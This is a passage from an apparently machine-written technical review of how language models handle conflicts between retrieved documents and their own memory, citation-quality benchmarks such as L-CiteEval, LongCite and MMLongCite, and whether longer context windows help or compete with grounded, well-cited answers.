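| Override silently | 14 | wrong, and hides the discrepancy | right only if memory is |
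| Follow and flag | 12 on the list, but possibly 14 now | right, with a useful extra | warned, but has to check |
| Decline | none | no help | not misled, but no help |

Someone who asks what the document says needs the model to answer from the document. A note that the model's knowledge disagrees does no harm if it's short. Declining to answer makes sense only if the document doesn't contain the answer.

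When someone asks what is true, the most useful response is usually to flag any disagreement between the document and the model's knowledge. In the worked example with a good document, a model that follows the document and flags every disagreement would flag 26 percent of its answers. Of those, 31 percent are wrong, compared with 2.7 percent of the rest. A user who checked only the flagged answers against another source could find four fifths of the errors.

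How useful flags are depends on how accurate the model's memory is. If memory were right half the time, no better than guessing between two possible answers, the model would flag half its answers, and 10 percent of both the flagged and unflagged answers would be wrong. Whether the model flags an answer should therefore depend on how confident it is in its memory. Even then, most flags will be false alarms when the documents are reliable.

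In the worked example, a model that declines to answer whenever the sources disagree withholds 18 right answers for every 8 wrong ones it prevents. Declining is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a right one does good. That may be true for a question about a drug dose, but it's unlikely for one about the number of chairs in a meeting room.

Declining to answer is easier to defend when the passages don't support any answer, but telling a model to do this doesn't always work. Filice and colleagues compared ways of deciding when an answer is safe to show, using a score that rewards supported answers and penalises both unsupported ones and unnecessary refusals. Telling models to say they didn't know when the passages lacked the answer raised the score by about 4 points for two models with 70 billion parameters or more, but lowered it by between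 2.5 and 7.7 points for four models with 10 billion or fewer. Checking the model's answer against the passages after it was written raised the score for all six.

To flag a disagreement between the document and the model's memory, a system also needs to know what the model would have answered without the document. The simplest way is to ask the question twice, once with the document and once without, but this takes more compute. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) instead asks the model for its own answer with the document in view, and acknowledges that this is not the same as an answer from memory alone. A model that has just read 12 in the document may report 12 as its own answer, and the user would get no warning.

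## Whether longer context windows help or compete with faithfulness

Most tests of conflicts between a model's memory and a document use short passages. A long report gives the model more places to look for an answer, and gives the user more text to search when checking that answer. In 2024, when GPT-4o could take in 128,000 tokens, researchers began to score answers and citations together on long documents.

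### Answers and citations scored separately

In *L-CiteEval* (2024), Tang, Zhou and colleagues gave 11 models 2,080 problems from 11 tasks, with contexts of about 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. The tasks included questions about one document, questions that required several documents, summaries, long dialogues and searches for sentences planted in unrelated text. Where the original texts were too short, they added other texts that had few names in common with the question. They divided each context into numbered pieces of 128 or 256 tokens and told the models to follow every statement with the number of a piece that supported it.

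For questions, the main answer score was recall, which measures how much of the reference answer appears in the model's answer. An entailment model checked the citations, and citation F1 combines citation recall and precision. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | One document: answer recall | One document: citation F1 | Several documents: answer recall | Several documents: citation F1 |
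|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.0 | 37.4 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | 70.4 | 33.5 | 87.4 | 56.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 67.3 | 28.1 | 78.0 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.1 | 26.1 | 76.4 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2-57B | 61.7 | 3.8 | 57.5 | 13.6 |

On questions about one document, Qwen2-57B's answer recall was 88 percent of GPT-4o's, but its citation F1 was only about a ninth of GPT-4o's. Scoring only the answers would have made the two models look fairly similar.

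Tang and colleagues conclude that open and closed models show "minor differences" in their answers, but their recall table shows larger gaps. With several documents, the open models Qwen2-57B and Llama-3.1-70B trailed GPT-4o by 30 and 11 points. Tang and colleagues also conclude that open models cite much worse than closed ones, but this has exceptions. OpenAI's o1-mini, a closed reasoning model, cited worse than Llama-3.1-70B on summaries and on questions that needed several documents.

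### Whether poor citations mean answers from memory

Tang and colleagues infer from the weak citations that open models tend to answer from memory rather than the context. This is possible, since some questions are about Wikipedia topics and Beatrix Potter stories that a model may well have seen in training.

But memory can't easily explain the results on planted text. On the task of finding a planted sentence, Qwen2-57B scored 91.3 for its answers, slightly above GPT-4o's 89.2, but its citation F1 was 15.4 against GPT-4o's 76.4. On the task of collecting planted items scattered through a text, Qwen2-57B was right 63.6 percent of the time, with a citation F1 of 4.2. A model is unlikely to have seen the planted text in training, and Tang and colleagues describe synthetic tests as a way to remove the influence of memory. Qwen2-57B almost certainly found these answers in the text but failed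 to give the correct number for their location.

*LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports similarly poor citations in open models but gives a different explanation. The models often wrote citations in the wrong format and were weak at finding evidence for what they had written. Some L-CiteEval figures fit this explanation. Mistral-Nemo averaged 0.68 citations per answer on single-document questions, so many of its answers must have had none that the scoring program could read. Such an answer gets no credit for its citations even if the model took every word from the document.

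Editing the documents would be a better test. When Abbas and colleagues changed numbers in short passages, most answers from the later Qwen2.5 models matched the edited text.

### Length, difficulty and retrieval

Tang and colleagues padded the same questions to three lengths to isolate the effect of length. The answer score in the table is recall for questions and Rouge-L, which measures overlapping wording, for summaries.

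| Model and task | Score | Up to 8K tokens | 8K–16K | 16K–32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, questions about stories | citation F1 | 62.1 | 46.7 | 33.3 |
| | answer | 62.6 | 61.4 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o, several documents | citation F1 | 65.7 | 63.5 | 63.8 |
| | answer | 95.7 | 95.3 | 89.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, several documents | citation F1 | 51.8 | 40.6 | 40.8 |
| | answer | 85.3 | 81.0 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, summaries of government reports | citation F1 | 57.6 | 43.6 | 17.6 |
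| | answer | 25.4 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

On the story questions, GPT-4o's citation score fell by nearly half as the context grew, while its answers stayed as good as before. Tang and colleagues describe GPT-4o as stable with length, which is true of its multi-document tasks but not of this one. The samples are small, and not every model showed this pattern: Llama-3.1-8B's answers and citations got worse together. But a developer who tracked only GPT-4o's answers to the story questions would have concluded that the extra text did no harm.

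The researchers also sorted questions into easy, medium and hard, according to how well GPT-4o had answered them. On the stories, Llama-3.1-70B's answer recall fell from 94.2 on easy questions to 24.6 on hard ones, but its citation F1 rose from 43.8 to 58.8. Some questions may have been classed as hard only because the models worded their answers differently from the reference answers. Across all the tasks, citation quality didn't consistently rise or fall with difficulty, so users can't predict whether a model's citations will be good from how well it answers a type of question.

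Citations improved when a retrieval program picked the 32 pieces most relevant to each question and the models answered from those alone. Llama-3.1-70B then cited about as well as GPT-4o or better. Answers got slightly worse, which Tang and colleagues attribute to passages the program missed. Part of the gain in citations may come from the shorter context, since 32 pieces come to only about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. On summaries of the shortest government reports, Llama-3.1-70B had matched GPT-4o without retrieval.

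### Looking at a passage and using it

Tang and colleagues also examined attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a model gives each earlier token when it writes the next one. For two open models on two tasks, they counted the correct citations in each answer and the correct passages among those that received the most attention. The correlation between the two counts was above 0.7 in every case. They conclude that a model's citations can help verify whether it is answering from the context.

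That goes too far, because they measured attention while the model was writing the citation, which comes after the statement. A model that post-rationalises also has to attend to a passage to write its number. The correlation shows that the models weren't picking numbers at random, but not that the passages produced the answers.

A later benchmark, *MMLongCite*, gives another reason for caution. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, paid close attention to the right evidence but cited it badly. Its answers in those cases scored only 38.9 out of 100. The researchers call this a failure to use evidence rather than to see it.

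### Citations for images and video

MMLongCite has 2,280 problems based on long documents, slides, photographs and video, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models must cite the image, video frame or passage that supports each statement, and GPT-5.2 judges both the answers and the citations.

On a task that requires finding details in a large set of images, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.5 for its answers and 81.3 for its citations, while GLM-4.6V scored 78.1 and 42.6. Zhou and colleagues found that citation scores fell substantially faster than answer scores as the context grew on nearly every task, though Gemini 3 Pro stayed almost level. Newer models therefore still show the pattern GPT-4o showed on stories in 2024, but the best have largely overcome it up to 128,000 tokens.

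Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help. When Zhou and colleagues switched it on in MiMo-VL-7B-RL, the model's answer score on single-document questions rose from 55.3 to 61.6, but its citation recall fell from 46.0 to 33.1. They suggest that reasoning makes a model cautious about citing, so it leaves out relevant evidence. With GLM-4.6V, reasoning improved both answers and citations on most tasks, so the trade-off probably depends on how developers train the model.

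Another way to fit more into a context window is to pack several pages into one image. When the same pages were packed 16 to an image instead of four, Gemini 3 Pro's score for answers about long documents fell from 85.3 to 70.3, and its score for citing the pages it used fell from 84.7 to 63.8.

### How much text a citation should cover

A citation to an entire 300-page report is nearly useless for checking a number, so developers often make models cite single sentences. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether this affects citation quality. They gave four open models the same documents, divided into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. Because citing longer blocks means citing more text, they compared only statements with similar numbers of cited sentences.

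In 12 of 16 comparisons, citations were best with blocks of four to eight sentences, about a paragraph. When Llama-3.3-70B cited between 8 and 15 sentences for a statement, its citation F1 was 0.37 with single sentences and 0.67 with blocks of eight. Moving from single sentences to the block size with the best citations changed the four models' overall correctness only slightly, by between −2.3 and +4.4 percent.

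Wang and colleagues explain the difference with a question about a medieval nobleman, Alberic III. The model answered correctly but cited only the sentence with his name, not the following sentences, which contained the family relationship it was asked about. A citation to the whole paragraph would have included them.

Part of the gain comes from the scoring, however, because a block counts as relevant if any of it is. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences, of which two support its statement. Precision is 2/8 if they count as eight citations but 1 if they count as one block, though the reader gets the same text. Wang and colleagues reply that citation recall, which doesn't depend on how the text is divided, also gets worse with the longest blocks. That shows that longer isn't always better, but not how much of the improvement from sentences to paragraphs is real. The counting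 rule inflates precision, which for one model, GPT-OSS-120B, rose from 0.31 with blocks of two to 0.85 with blocks of 16.

The format can also change which model looks best. On statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, beat both of the largest models when blocks were two sentences long but lost to both when blocks were four sentences long. A developer who chose a model by its sentence-level citations could therefore pick the wrong one for a product that cites paragraphs. L-CiteEval is less open to this objection because its pieces of 128 or 256 tokens each hold roughly three to seven sentences.

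The study didn't measure how easily people could check the citations. In the comparison where Llama-3.3-70B gained most, the models cited about nine separate sentences for each statement, and the judge found only 30 to 39 percent of them relevant. A reader checking a statement would have to find all nine in different parts of the text. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of citations themselves and report, only as an impression, that they often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences, while with blocks of 16 or more sentences the main work was finding the relevant part.

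### Windows of a million tokens

By late 2026, context windows of about a million tokens were common. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can fill 922,000. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and the headline of NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* gives the same figure. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reports that even Meta's smallest model, Muse Ember, has a million-token window.

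Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) dates the first million-token window to early 2024, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and notes that Llama 4 later advertised 10 million. Since then, the largest laboratories have mostly stayed near a million, while smaller companies compete on length. Riley (2026), in *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory*, and Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*, report launches from the first week of December, but an advertised memory size doesn't show how much of the text a model can use.

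The best-known warning about this is a report from Chroma, whose researchers tested 18 models on simple tasks and changed only the amount of text. In one test, they took a collection of essays, inserted a sentence about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and asked the models what that advice was. Models did worse as the text grew longer, and their scores fell faster when the question was less similar to the inserted sentence. Adding a single similar sentence, such as one about advice from a college professor, also lowered their scores. Claude models often answered that they could not find the advice, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

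Chroma works on retrieval, so it has an interest in showing that long windows fall short, and the models it tested are now old. But its objection to the simplest tests still holds, because a model can find the answer by matching words when the question repeats those of the hidden sentence. In NoLiMa, a harder benchmark that Chroma describes, the hidden sentence might be "Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum" and the question might be which character has been to Helsinki. To answer well, the model needs both the document and its own knowledge that the museum is in Helsinki.

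### How fast usable length has grown

A common test in 2026 is the eight-needle version of MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). The model is given a long conversation containing several nearly identical requests and has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third. The table gives scores for context lengths close to a million tokens.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% |
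| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% |

The scores for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI and cover texts of 512,000 to a million tokens. BestHub's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* relays Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other two scores come from the blog CodingFleet. Small gaps between scores mean little because the companies may have run the test differently.

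Large gaps in scores show that the advertised context window was a poor guide to performance for most of 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9 percent between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, according to CodingFleet, but about 26 percent at a million. Progress was also uneven, since Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. By September, Willison thought OpenAI might have overcome one of the lasting problems with long contexts.

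Google reports a similar result on GraphWalks, a test in which a model gets a long list of links between points and has to follow them. Gemini 4 Neon scored 95.2 percent on texts of 256,000 to a million tokens. CodingFleet reports that GPT-5.5 scored 45.4 and 58.5 percent at a million tokens, depending on the version of the task.

The advertised context length of the leading models has hardly changed since early 2024, while the length they can use has grown to nearly match it, at least on tests of finding information in the context.

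Progress in groundedness is harder to measure because the tests keep changing. On questions that combine several documents, GPT-4o scored a citation F1 of 56.1 in 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 84.0 in MMLongCite. The newer test uses page images and a different judge, so the difference is only a rough sign of progress. In their audit, Seo and colleagues found that unsupported citations were still common in spring 2026.

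FACTS Grounding, a well-known groundedness test that Google DeepMind launched in December 2024, scores whether an answer keeps to a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. Vectara's leaderboard, also well known, ranks models by how often their summaries add something the source doesn't support. Neither test requires the model to show where in the document its support lies. The benchmarks that do require this use contexts much shorter than a million tokens, up to 48,000 in L-CiteEval and 128,000 in MMLongCite. A user who fills a million-token window therefore has good evidence that the model can find a planted passage, but very little about whether its citations will be right.

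### What longer windows make possible

A model cannot cite a clause that isn't in its context. If a contract and its amendments don't fit in the window, a retrieval program has to choose which parts to include, and it may leave out the amendment that changes the notice period. The model's answer about the notice period will then be grounded in the text it received but still be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much correctness a model's answers lose when it adds citations. They had GLM-4 answer questions about long documents in several ways, and compared the correctness of each answer with that of an answer written from the whole document without citations.

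| What the model read before answering | When it added citations | Citation F1 | Correctness compared with a plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole document | while answering | 65.4 | 95% |
| 40 retrieved pieces of 128 tokens | while answering | 72.5 | 87% |
| 40 retrieved sentences | while answering | 79.1 | 79% |
| the whole document | afterwards, by searching the whole document | 57.3 | 100% |
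| the whole document | afterwards, by searching retrieved pieces | 65.8 | 100% |

Retrieval produced the best citations but the worst answers. The loss was greatest on summaries of government reports, where the correctness score fell from 65.9 to 29.0 when the model received only 40 sentences. This is a harsh test, because nobody could summarise a long report from 40 sentences. On questions about a single document, the score fell only from 88.1 to 85.7. Retrieval therefore loses little for a user who needs one fact, but someone who needs an overview, or needs to know that no other clause contradicts the answer, has good reason to want the whole document in the context window.

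The last two rows keep 100 percent of the correctness because the model finishes its answer before it looks for sources, which makes the citations post-rationalisations by design. A developer who wanted the most accurate answers with reasonably good citations would choose this method, and neither score would show that the citations had not influenced the answers.

### What longer windows make harder

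If a token averages three quarters of a word, GPT-6 Astra's maximum input is about 690,000 words, which would take a person 46 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Nobody will check an answer against that much text without a pointer to the right place, so users depend more on a model's citations as the amount of text it can read grows. In the earlier calculation, a longer context increases the effort of a check, and a correct citation reduces it again.

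Tracing by deletion also gets more expensive as the context grows, since ContextCite usually needs 32 to 256 runs. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra. If each run keeps half of a full window, tracing one answer would cost between $148 and $1,180 for input alone. For a context of 8,000 tokens, the cost would be between $1.28 and about $10. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is a fifth cheaper, which makes little difference. Google takes 95 percent off the price of input that Gemini 4 Neon has already processed, but this discount helps less when every run removes different sentences.

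Better accuracy doesn't ensure better citations either. The search agents that other researchers had trained to give correct answers cited no better than the model they came from. Zhou and colleagues found that as the context gets longer, citations usually get worse before answers do, so a developer who extends the window until accuracy starts to fall may already have made the citations worse.

Many users would also gain nothing from a window of 10 million tokens, because their documents, such as a membership list, a lease or a set of meeting minutes, take up a small part of one million. A more reliable link to the right passage would help them every time they checked an answer.

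### Whether the two really compete

The second half of LongCite is the experiment that bears most directly on competition for money and data. Zhang and colleagues had GLM-4 write a question and an answer for each of 50,000 documents of up to 128,000 tokens. A program then searched the document for support for each sentence of the answer, and GLM-4 attached the retrieved passages as citations and narrowed them down to sentences. Zhang and colleagues discarded examples in which fewer than a fifth of the statements had a citation, which left 44,600.

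They trained two small open models on these examples, and again on the same questions and answers with the citations removed.

| Model | Correctness after training without citations | Correctness after training with citations | Citation F1 after training with citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| GLM-4-9B | 65.6 | 70.4 | 69.2 |

Training with citations also improved the answers, and both models cited better than GPT-4o, which scored 65.6. Zhang and colleagues compared answers by hand and suggest two reasons for the improvement. The models had become better at finding evidence, and they could use the citation numbers they had already written to track which parts of the document they had covered, so they didn't draw mainly on the beginning. These explanations rest on a few examples. GPT-4o also assigned all the scores, and nobody edited the documents to see whether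 the answers changed to match. The training citations were chosen to support answers that had already been written, so the models may have learned to search well for support without learning to report what they had used.

Training each model took only 18 hours on 32 processors, or 576 processor-hours. That excludes the much earlier work of getting the models to read 128,000 tokens, but it suggests that a developer who already has a long-context model can add citations with little further training. The two lines of research also share people and material, since LongCite's test reuses documents from LongBench, a long-context benchmark that some of the same researchers had built.

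Answer quality and citation quality do conflict, but mostly when a developer puts a model to use. Asking a model that wasn't trained to cite to do so while it answers can make its answers worse. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's correctness fell from 78.2 to 69.4, though Claude 3 Sonnet's fell only from 78.3 to 77.6. Retrieval improves citations but makes answers less complete. Step-by-step reasoning can improve answers but reduce citation recall. In each case the developer has to choose between the two, and one who measures only accuracy will choose worse citations without noticing.

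Context length and faithfulness compete for attention. NDTV Profit's report on Gemini 4 Neon gives nine test scores, including one for reasoning over long contexts, but none for citations. In its roundup, TecAdmin promises readers each model's price and context window size. Buyers can easily compare context windows but have no similar figure for how often a model's citations support its claims, which gives companies more reason to work on length.

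Tests with planted text already come close to testing groundedness, because the model can't know the planted sentence from training and has to find it in the context. The testers also know exactly where the sentence is, which L-CiteEval used to score citations at up to 48,000 tokens. Companies that now report eight-needle scores at a million tokens could test citations too, at little extra expense, by also asking their models for the location of the planted text.
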